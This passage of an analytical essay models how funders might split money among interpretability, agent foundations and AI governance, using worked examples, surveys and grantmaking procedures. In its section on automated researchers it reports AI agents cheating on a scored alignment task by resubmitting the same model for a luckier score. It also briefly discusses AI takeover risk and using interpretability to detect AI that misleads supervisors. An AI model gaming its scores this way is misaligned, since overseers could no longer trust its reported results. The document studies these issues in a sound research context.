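P = g·s₁ + (1 − g)·s₀,

where P is the chance that alignment research succeeds in time, g is the chance of a pause, s₁ is the chance of success with a pause, and s₀ is the chance of success without one. Suppose g is 0.1, s₁ is 0.5 and s₀ is 0.2, so P is 0.23. One unit of money for governance raises g by 0.01. A unit for agent foundations raises s₁ by 0.02 and s₀ by only 0.001, because theory needs time. A unit for interpretability raises s₁ by 0.004 and s₀ by 0.003. These inputs are invented too.

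| One more unit for | Formula for the gain in P | If g = 0.1 | If g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 0.01 × (s₁ − s₀) | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Agent foundations | g × 0.02 + (1 − g) × 0.001 | 0.0029 | 0.0086 |
| Interpretability | g × 0.004 + (1 − g) × 0.003 | 0.0031 | 0.0034 |

The three gains are almost equal if the chance of a pause is 10 percent, but at 40 percent the gain from agent foundations is more than twice either of the others, even though the theory is the same. A funder therefore can't score agent foundations without first making a political judgment about how likely a pause is.

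Research progress also changes the value of governance. If each unit has the same effect, ten units for agent foundations would raise s₁ to 0.7 and s₀ to 0.21. The difference between them would grow from 0.3 to 0.49, so a unit of governance would raise P by 0.0049 instead of 0.0030. If a funder also paid for ten units of governance, P would rise by 0.078 in total. Adding the gains from each grant alone gives 0.059, so scoring the grants separately would miss about a quarter of the benefit.

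Research can also make a pause less valuable by making researchers more likely to succeed without one. If progress in interpretability raised s₀ from 0.2 to 0.4 while s₁ stayed at 0.5, a unit of governance would gain only 0.001.

The model leaves out the more direct links between the lines of work. For example, an interpretability finding might alarm governments and make a pause more likely. If each unit of interpretability also raised g by 0.002, its gain would go from 0.0031 to about 0.0037. Governance can also make interpretability more useful without a pause, for instance by requiring companies to act on what audits find.

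Published estimates suggest that political will makes a large difference to AI risk. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes scenarios ranging from strong international cooperation to almost no effort on safety. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent in the best scenario and 75 percent in the worst. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst to the best would therefore lower the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. Even so, he thinks work should mainly target the middle scenarios, in which companies make some effort but governments do not impose a long slowdown. How much a scenario matters depends on how likely it is, how much funders can change it, and how safe it would be.

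The simple formula also omits the costs of a slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research, and research that makes AI more capable. Slowing the capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people for longer to the dangers of the current level. Gan separates that risk, which grows with time, from the risk of each step up in capability, which is the same however slowly the company takes it. A slowdown helps only if the added safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

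### Published models of AI risk spending

Economists have mostly asked how much society should spend on reducing AI risk in total. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a version of the equal-margin rule. Society should spend until another dollar is worth as much in lower risk as it would be in consumption. In its simplest form, the rule is

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

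Here s is the share of income to spend, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones's cautious inputs are an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180 years of average consumption, which give a share of about 1.8 percent.

Instead of using a logarithm, his full model assumes that each additional dollar removes a fixed proportion of the remaining avoidable risk, so total risk falls toward a floor. With his main assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8 percent. The average across many random combinations of inputs is above 8 percent.

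A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post that discusses Jones's work, asked how much risk each dollar removes in the model. Jones did not estimate this from past spending. His main assumption is that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and he also tried values from 0 to 99 percent. With his other main assumptions unchanged, his equation puts the best share of GDP to spend at zero if a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the avoidable risk. The best share is about 7 percent if a year's GDP would remove 99 percent, because a little money would then remove almost all of the avoidable risk.

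*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much society would pay to remove the risk altogether. It finds that even with the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid catastrophe. But the calculation assumes that this spending makes a good outcome certain, so a funder can't use it to work out how much a dollar of research would reduce the risk.

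*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that each year of alignment research reduces existential risk by about 1 percentage point. This is equivalent to assuming that the risk starts at 50 percent and that the field needs about 50 years to solve the problem. Dividing the 1 point among the roughly 300 technical FTEs that McAleese estimated for 2022 gives about 0.003 points per person per year. This is a field-wide average, so it is a poor guide to what another theorist or engineer would add.

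Some models of training programmes count years of research instead of estimating risk, multiplying each year by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. The relevance score is a judgement, and a score ten times higher makes the programme look ten times better. A legislator's adviser who publishes no research would score zero in such a model, so it can't compare interpretability with governance.

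These models support spending much more on AI risk if the money is reasonably effective, but none of them shows how to divide it among interpretability, agent foundations and governance, so a funder has to work out the split some other way.

### How experts rank research areas

Expert surveys are the closest thing to published weights. The most detailed is *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate technical work on AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so. The survey listed 105 research areas, and respondents chose the categories they knew best.

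Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale of 1 to 5. The first, which measured importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second, which measured tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements.

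| Research area | Rank | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How language models reason, and its limits | 12 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Changing early training to make models easier to interpret | 27 | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) | 15.20 |
| How a model's internal structure develops in training | 50 | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | 12.32 |
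| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 55 | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 |
| Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 59 | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities. A funder who used this ranking might therefore put the next $10 million outside interpretability, agent foundations and governance.

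The ranking gives some support to the shift toward practical work in interpretability. Respondents rated validating and applying interpretability methods well above analyzing features and circuits, which is closer to full reverse engineering. They did so months before Nanda and colleagues published their case for practical work. The two areas closest to agent foundations scored slightly above feature and circuit analysis, so the survey gives little reason to choose between agent foundations and that kind of interpretability.

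Raters disagreed about feature and circuit analysis more than any other area except one. Its seven importance ratings had a variance of 2.95, which is very high on a 5-point scale, and the range within roughly two standard errors of the mean is about 2.1 to 4.7. By contrast, the ratings for applying interpretability methods were among the most consistent in the survey. With so few ratings, the 0.1-point difference between embedded agency and circuit analysis is not meaningful.

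The survey's tractability question comes close to measuring marginal return, because it is about what an additional $10 million would do. Its two-year limit puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The importance question is about solving a whole area, and its scale can't separate large benefits from very large ones. An expert could give two areas a 5 even if solving one would cut the risk by 5 percent and solving the other would cut it by half.

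A funder therefore cannot use the product of the ratings as a weight in the formula for U. Even the ranking depends on the scale. The top two areas in the table tie at 17.5, but if the same answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, applying interpretability methods would score about 10.1 and the other area 10.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance from their survey, so it can't be used to compare governance with technical research. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which drew on advice from more than 20 experts, covers both policy and engineering, but only for AI security. It ranks areas separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective areas were shared resources, assessment methods and incident response. Separate rankings are useful to funders because extra money for an important problem may do less good than the same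 money spent elsewhere.

For governance more broadly, the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to review 34 areas of AI safety and 77 organisations. Dickens concludes that advocacy and communication to get policies adopted are neglected compared with technical and policy research. This is one person's judgement after a rapid review, but it covers the comparison that the larger survey leaves out.

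### Work that may do harm

A logarithm never falls as spending rises, so the formula for U assumes that more money always helps. But interpretability could speed up AI development, and a campaign could provoke a backlash. If each additional dollar in line i does harm hᵢ, its marginal return becomes

aᵢ/xᵢ − hᵢ.

In the worked example, suppose each unit spent on governance does 0.005 of harm, one eighth of its marginal return at the best division. The best grant to governance then falls from 10 to about 5, and agent foundations receives the difference. If each unit spent on interpretability did 0.03 of harm, additional units would do more harm than good once total spending passed 167. Others already spend 200 on interpretability, so another grant would make things worse even though the field had done good overall.

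A survey respondent raised the concern that research on forecasting new abilities, the highest-ranked area, might also help companies produce them, and that the gain in capability could cancel the gain in safety. The same concern applies to how companies divide their computing power. Gan finds that fixing the share for safety research in advance has little downside if that research does not make AI more capable, but that gains in capability can change which plans are feasible.

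The philosophical paper *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) argues that if AI systems will eventually fail whatever people do, safety work may only delay the failure until the systems are powerful enough to do much more damage. On this view, ordinary measures against a known danger are still worthwhile, unless they encourage faster development. The argument depends on failure being inevitable. If safety work has a reasonable chance of preventing the worst failure altogether, that benefit could outweigh the danger of delay.

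Funders rarely know hᵢ, but they can look for its likely causes. An audit that stays confidential between a regulator and a company probably speeds up development less than a published method for finding and fixing a model's weaknesses. If a project's benefits and harms could both be large, the funder may not know whether its return is positive or negative, and should look harder for evidence before giving the project more money.

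### False precision

Sceptics can fairly object that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. In the pause model, agent foundations ranks last when the chance of a pause is 10 percent and first when it is 12 percent, and nobody can forecast a treaty that accurately. A funder who reported the difference between gains of 0.0029 and 0.0031 as real would be misleading themselves and others.

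Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, that he could not say exactly how much we should spend, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a response to an early draft, noted the huge uncertainty about the inputs but argued against abandoning important problems for lack of data. Funders have to divide their money anyway, and any division implies weights, which other people can check only if they are written down.

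Some conclusions also hold across a wide range of inputs. In Gan's scenarios, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one case and from 25 to 14 percent in the other. Gan describes these figures as results of a scenario that depends on judgements about risk, not as estimates. But the point at which it becomes cheaper to take computing power from capability research than from customers is the same in both cases. People who disagree about the danger could therefore still agree on where the computing power should come from.

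A funder can present the worked example similarly, by giving the range of weights that supports each decision. With the other weights unchanged, agent foundations should receive some funding if its weight is above about 0.33, governance if its weight is above about 6.3, and interpretability if its weight is above 8. A critic can then argue that governance's weight is 5 without disputing a precise grant of $10 million.

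By these estimates, the first dollar for agent foundations returns about five times as much as the first dollar for governance. Agent foundations would still come first if one estimate were wrong by a factor of three, but governance would come first if agent foundations were overestimated and governance underestimated by that much. Errors of that size are plausible because the agent foundations estimate depends on unproven theorems and the governance estimate depends on future elections.

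Better evidence on a weight can be worth a lot of money. Suppose the funder thinks the weight of agent foundations is equally likely to be 2 or 0.2. Without a study, the best plan uses the average, 1.1, and gives about $20 million to agent foundations and $30 million to governance. If a study could reveal the true weight first, the funder would give $40 million to agent foundations and $10 million to governance if the weight were 2, and everything to governance if it were 0.2. The expected improvement is worth as much as adding about $10 million to the $50 million budget, so the funder should be willing to pay up to roughly that much for the study.

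Real studies are much less conclusive, but funders have also paid far less for them. Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* records a recommended grant of $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt to investigate which projects would do most to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI. That is about 0.01 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

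## Adjusting the split for timelines, automated research and disagreement

A theorem or a treaty helps only if it comes before the danger it is meant to prevent. The formulas for marginal returns mostly left out timing, so a funder has to adjust the weight given to each line of work for how long its results take.

### The cost of delay

The simplest adjustment is

value = size of the benefit × chance that dangerous AI arrives after the result.

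Suppose, with invented numbers, that practical interpretability yields a benefit of 1 after three years and agent foundations yields a benefit of 2 after ten. Suppose also that dangerous AI has a 70 percent chance of being more than three years away and a 30 percent chance of being more than ten years away. The expected benefit is then 0.7 for interpretability and 0.6 for agent foundations. Agent foundations would move ahead if the chance of having ten years rose above 35 percent.

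If automated research cut the ten years to three, the values would be 0.7 and 1.4. A much smaller speed-up would also change the order. If the chance of still being in time falls linearly between year three and year ten, the two lines of work are equal in value when the slow one finishes about eleven months early.

However, the AI systems that speed up theory could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose theory takes five years instead of ten, but the chance of having three years falls to 50 percent and the chance of having five falls to 20 percent. The quick line is then worth 0.5 and theory 0.4, so the quick line again has the higher value.

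### Which work to do early

Philosopher Toby Ord's *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) examines when an hour of work against a distant catastrophe does the most good. Ord first gives a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant risks poorly, so someone who spends ten years on AI safety may learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway.

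He then gives four reasons to start early:

- Course setting: changing a field's direction does more good before people have spent years going the wrong way.
- Self-improvement: skills and efficient organisations pay off for longer if people build them early.
- Growth: early recruits and investments bring in more people and money.
- Serial depth: some research consists of steps that people can only take in order, so adding staff at the end doesn't help.

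Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. He was least sure about serial depth, because his examples from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. He also accepted that some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is real and to attract academics. One commenter went further and argued that people learn things from concrete research that they can't learn from planning.

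Ord's advice depended on having a lot of time. The surveys he used gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which were about 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 20 percent a year becomes about 95 times larger in 25 years, but less than twice as large in three. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years can therefore accept his reasoning and still put most of their money into direct work now. Nearsightedness also matters less to them because the dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones, and this similarity strengthens the case for interpretability.

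Of the three areas, agent foundations has the longest series of steps that must be done in order, which is a reason to start early. But early work in this area is also the most likely to be misdirected, because theorists have to guess what future agents will be like.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work and risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive. Only the people working now can help if dangerous AI comes soon, while later researchers can still work on it if it comes late.

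### How fast to spend

Ord's argument is qualitative, but in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) turned similar considerations into a model of how much to spend each year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI risk and divides it among research, influence and savings. Influence means control over how AI develops, gained through personal contacts or legislation, so it is close to governance work. Interpretability and agent foundations both count as research, so the model can't show how to divide money between them.

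The funder tries to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate, d, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Q depends on the research and influence built up so far and follows an S-shaped curve, so money does little at first, then a lot, then little again.

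Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion, which grew by 20 percent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 percent, and they used a discount rate of 2 percent. They assumed that doubling a year's research spending produces 23 percent more new research, and that doubling spending on influence produces 15 percent more new influence. They also assumed that influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years without further spending, while research loses only about 3 percent a year. If so, a funder who pays for political contacts many years before they matter will have to keep paying to maintain them.

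The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The ranges reflect small inconsistencies in the published figures.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3 percent at most. Compared with spending 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence, the best schedule raised U by 39 percent in the medium case for 2030. It raised U by less than 2 percent in the hard case for 2050, so timing matters little when the problem is both hard and distant.

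Research and influence each received about half the money in every case in the table. This result depends on guesses about diminishing returns and about how well research and influence can replace each other. If research could fully replace influence, nearly all the money would go to research. In the model, the best spending rate is faster with a higher discount rate or a larger starting budget, and slower if capital grows more slowly. If a warning shortly before AGI let the funder spend 10 percent of its money in the last six months, U would rise by 36 percent.

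The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one. He and Corlouer consider the model's treatment of research by outsiders its biggest weakness. For governance, a more important omission is that spending cannot delay AGI in the model, so a campaign for a pause gets no credit for its main purpose.

The starting budget also shows a danger of saving. It was based on an estimate that the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. FTX went bankrupt the month after the model appeared.

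Current forecasts still cover most of the range in the table. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2040 when Cook and Corlouer wrote. By July 2026, the site's forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median of 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives this century. The institute thinks its median expert is probably underestimating progress.

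Coefficient Giving responds to this range by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. It also thinks money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and make plans.

### What automated researchers have done

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do one kind of safety research. They chose ten known faults, including deception, obeying jailbreaks, and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score before trying again. The score on each test was

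(result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests. This mean falls to zero if there is no improvement on any one test, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving results on only the easiest test. For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

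Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. They asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI result was partly due to luck, as it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

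Agents were caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. More determined cheating might be harder to catch. The experiment also covered only faults that people already knew how to measure, and agents that worked toward a single test did not find methods that worked more widely. The agents' success therefore depended on people having built several good tests.

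The evidence on theory comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, about two months after publishing *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so the claimed progress covers roughly one problem in eleven.

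Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a computer-checked proof.

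Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have such a proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list would help a funder of theory see what kinds of problem still need people.

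### Which line gains most

Automation speeds up only the parts of a project that AI can do. If AI can do a share a of the work, and does it k times as fast, then

new time = old time × (1 − a + a/k).

AI that works ten times as fast as people would have to do about 78 percent of the work to cut ten years to three. The shares below are guesses that show how the lines of work might differ.

| Line of work | Old time | Share AI can do | New time |
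|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3 years | 80% | 0.8 years |
| Agent foundations | 10 years | 50% | 5.5 years |
| Governance work | 5 years | 20% | 4.1 years |

Interpretability speeds up the most proportionally, because so much of it is writing code and running quick experiments, but agent foundations saves the most years. Using the chances from the delay example, the value of agent foundations rises from 0.6 to about 1.1, while the value of interpretability can't rise above 1 however fast the research becomes.

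Resolution expects theory in particular to benefit, because proofs help researchers discard false ideas, and calls a proof "worth a thousand experiments". But it also says AI lacks the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing. Agent foundations may depend on that judgement more than most mathematics does, since much of the work is finding the right definitions. OpenAI's model mostly worked on problems that mathematicians could already state precisely.

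Governance work probably gains least from automated research. AI can compare drafts of a bill or summarise evidence, but a legislator still has to trust an adviser, and two governments still have to accept each other's inspectors. Opponents of regulation can also use the same tools.

### Who checks the results

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that people can evaluate experimental safety research more easily than conceptual research, which nobody can test experimentally. He hopes that AI can safely automate experimental research first, and that the results will then help people automate conceptual research. He also distinguishes between checking the research an AI produces and checking the process that produced it. Interpretability could help people check the process by showing whether the AI was trying to mislead its supervisors.

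One objection is that the conceptual work may go wrong without anyone noticing. Citing *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis and others, Chen and colleagues warn that people with flawed judgement may miss an AI's errors on work that is hard to supervise. Resolution, whose leader Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the paper, says it is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest. Another objection is that safety research may fall behind. The most serious faults may appear only when agents work for days, which makes experiments slow, while companies can measure new abilities more easily.

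Lean, the programming language OpenAI used, lets a computer check every step of a proof, but people still have to make sure the code proves the claim they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code for OpenAI's result on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about how fluids move, and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. A similar mismatch in a theorem about whether an agent is trustworthy could leave a developer with a valid proof of the wrong property.

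If AI makes results easier to produce, checking them becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a field goes from 10 results a year to 100, but its experts can check only 20. A donor who pays for more results adds nothing until someone pays for more checking. Good uses of the money would include new tests for poorly understood faults, independent auditors, and theorists who can judge whether a definition fits real systems.

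Falling research costs are also a reason to save. If the price of automated research halves every year, a dollar held for two years buys four times as much research. But it takes time to train the people who direct and check that research, so a funder could pay for their training now and save some money for computing.

### Acting when people disagree

Donors can't delay every grant until disagreements about timelines and automation are settled. Suppose a donor with $10 million is choosing between governance and agent foundations and takes two views seriously. One is that dangerous AI will arrive soon, and the other is that it will arrive late and theory is essential. The table shows how much good each $1 million does, again with invented numbers.

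| Grant | First view correct (60%) | Second view correct (40%) | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 8 | 3.8 |

A donor who backs the more likely view gives everything to governance and expects 34 units of good. A donor who maximizes expected good gives everything to agent foundations and expects 38. Giving 60% to governance and 40% to agent foundations, in proportion to the probability of each view, yields an expected 35.6.

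Coefficient Giving has adopted worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several plausible views. In this example, it does 2.4 fewer units of good than the best plan, but it prevents one unreliable number from deciding the whole split. If supporters of the second view claimed that theory does 800 units of good instead of 8, a donor who compared expected good would give theory everything, even if that view had only a 1 percent chance of being right. Under worldview diversification, the view would get 1 percent of the money. However, this approach can keep funding a view after its best opportunities have run out.

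Paying for evidence first can do more good than any of the three plans, just as it helped the funder who was unsure of agent foundations' weight. Economists call this improvement the value of information. A perfect study would let the donor choose the right line every time and do 6.2 units of good per $1 million. If the study cost $1 million, the remaining $9 million would do 55.8 units instead of 38. A study that identified the correct view only 70 percent of the time would still raise the total to about 41.8.

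Waiting for a study's results may delay a grant until it is useless. If the chance of that is more than about 9 percent, the less reliable study is no longer worth waiting for. Short timelines therefore favour studies that take weeks, or grants that fund useful work which also produces evidence. For example, a donor could fund a theorist for one year and see whether AI agents can extend the theorist's results.

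### Small donors and large funders

If returns are logarithmic, a gift of $100,000 to a line of work that receives $10 million lowers its marginal return by only about 1 percent. A small donor can therefore give everything to the best line, which will still be the best afterwards. A grant of $40 million to the same line would lower its marginal return by 80 percent, so a large funder has to spread its money to follow the equal-margin rule. A dominant funder also has reason to spread its money because, if it wrongly abandons a line, the groups working on it may close before anyone else can support them.

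Small donors who each concentrate on a different line of work can produce a balanced field, provided they think independently. Suppose nine donors give equal amounts, and each has a 60 percent chance of choosing the better of two lines. If they decide separately, there is a 73 percent chance that most of the money goes to the better line. If eight of them copy the first, the chance is only 60 percent. Copying may also make it look as if nine people had investigated the choice, when only one had.

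Even a donor who thinks independently has to allow for how others will react. If a large funder planned to cover a group's whole budget, it may respond to a small gift by giving less and spending the difference elsewhere. The gift then achieves

(1 − f) × v + f × w

per dollar, where f is the share that the funder withdraws, v is the value of money to the chosen group, and w is its value wherever the funder spends it instead. With f at 0.8, v at 4 and w at 3, the result is 3.2. The donor would do better to choose a group worth 3.5 that the large funder will never support.

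Donors who know this may each wait for someone else to pay. If two donors want the same project funded, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of leaving it to the other, there is a 25 percent chance that neither pays. Models of spending over time leave out this problem. Cook and Corlouer and *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* both assume that all donors decide together, and the second lets them change their spending only once a decade. Donors can reduce the risk by telling each other early which grants they will make and which they have decided against.

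## How funders turn a judgement into grants

Funders who have decided how much each line of work deserves still have to choose between applicants, and their method of choosing can change how the money is divided. For example, a theorist who impresses one evaluator but confuses five others may do well under one procedure and get nothing under another. AI safety funders mainly use four procedures: calls for proposals with ranked topics, searches by their own staff, a simulation called the S-process, and calls that governments run with pooled money.

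### Calls with ranked topics

In a ranked call, the funder's staff decide which topics they prefer before anyone applies, then judge written proposals. Open Philanthropy (2025), now called Coefficient Giving, listed 21 areas of technical research it wanted to fund. It starred its seven favourites and put a dagger on three areas where it would set a high bar. It encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid those three.

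| Area in interpretability or theory | Mark |
|---|---|
| Using knowledge of a model's internals for practical goals | Star |
| Monitoring activations | None |
| Finding how models represent features | None |
| Toy models for interpretability | None |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None |
| Designing more transparent models | Dagger |
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | None, but a favourite for theorists |
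| Theory of what training tends to produce | None |
| Conceptual clarity about AI risk, including the nature of agency | Dagger |
| New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence | Dagger |

Open Philanthropy starred practical interpretability because even a partial understanding of a model can reduce risk and working toward real goals is a good way to improve the methods. Applicants had to compare their method with the best alternative that doesn't use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders had done badly on this kind of test.

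Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the daggers on transparent models and conceptual work: these topics had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to" how much progress people could make on them, and its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The second reason concerns the funder's ability to judge the research rather than the research itself, so hiring a theorist to review proposals would address it better than a higher bar would. The main complaint about moonshots was a lack of clear progress, especially toward systems that could compete with current models on computational efficiency.

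Open Philanthropy's call for proposals favoured applied interpretability over agent foundations. Applicants who wanted to study agency needed a strong record in philosophically difficult fields, and Open Philanthropy preferred proposals with some link to experiments. Altair, who runs no experiments, would have started at a disadvantage. Open Philanthropy accepted that theory may become more necessary as AI systems become harder to test.

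The marks don't show how Open Philanthropy ranked governance, because policy applicants used a separate call. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to an AI-written summary. Proposals in separate calls don't compete directly, so whoever sets the two budgets decides the split between technical and governance work.

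### A programme officer's own search

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants now begin with its own staff's research. A programme officer looks for promising people, talks to them and to others who know their work, and proposes a grant. Coefficient Giving has shortened the process, so a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who investigated it. This let it approve the grant for Tsimerman's institute so quickly.

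Coefficient calls staff time the main limit on what it can achieve. Manifund counts 43 people on its AI-focused teams, so committing $1 billion in a year means about $23 million for each of them. An officer with more money than time has to compare grants by

good per hour = grant size × good per dollar ÷ hours of work.

Suppose a $20 million grant to a laboratory takes 100 hours to investigate and does 1 unit of good per $1 million, or 0.2 units per hour of investigation. A $200,000 grant to a theorist takes 20 hours and does 3 units of good per $1 million, or 0.03 units per hour. The grant officer should choose the laboratory, even though each dollar would do three times as much good with the theorist.

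This procedure therefore favours organisations that can use millions of dollars, and agent foundations has few such organisations. As of September 2026, most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient had ever made were from that year. Officers also encourage groups they already support to propose bigger plans. Governance groups have another advantage, because they can discuss a confidential legislative strategy with an officer but could hardly put it in an application that many evaluators will read.

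Coefficient is hiring to relieve the shortage, and it has passed responsibility for some small grants to other organisations. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, which takes 12 days on average to decide on grants of up to $200,000. The same month it launched Project Tailwind to find founders of new AI safety organisations and offer them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

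### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets several people direct money without having to agree. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the S stands for simulation. Part-time evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The donor draws similar curves for how much money to entrust to each recommender. Software then hands out the budget in small portions. Each portion goes to the recommender who is currently highest on the donor's curves, and from there to the applicant who is highest on that recommender's curves. The software updates all the values before handing out the next portion. The donor can adjust the final amounts.

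Suppose a donor has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so the recommenders take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. Three applicants ask for up to $200,000 each. The table shows how much good each recommender expects from each applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability laboratory | 9, then 7 | 4, then 3 |
| Agent foundations theorist | 0, then 0 | 9, then 5 |
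| Policy group | 8, then 6 | 8, then 6 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she values at 9. Ben gives his first $100,000 to the theorist. Ana then funds the policy group, which she values at 8, because she values a second $100,000 for the laboratory at only 7. Ben values a second $100,000 for the policy group at 6 and for the theorist at 5, so he funds the policy group. The laboratory and the theorist end up with $100,000 each, and the policy group gets $200,000.

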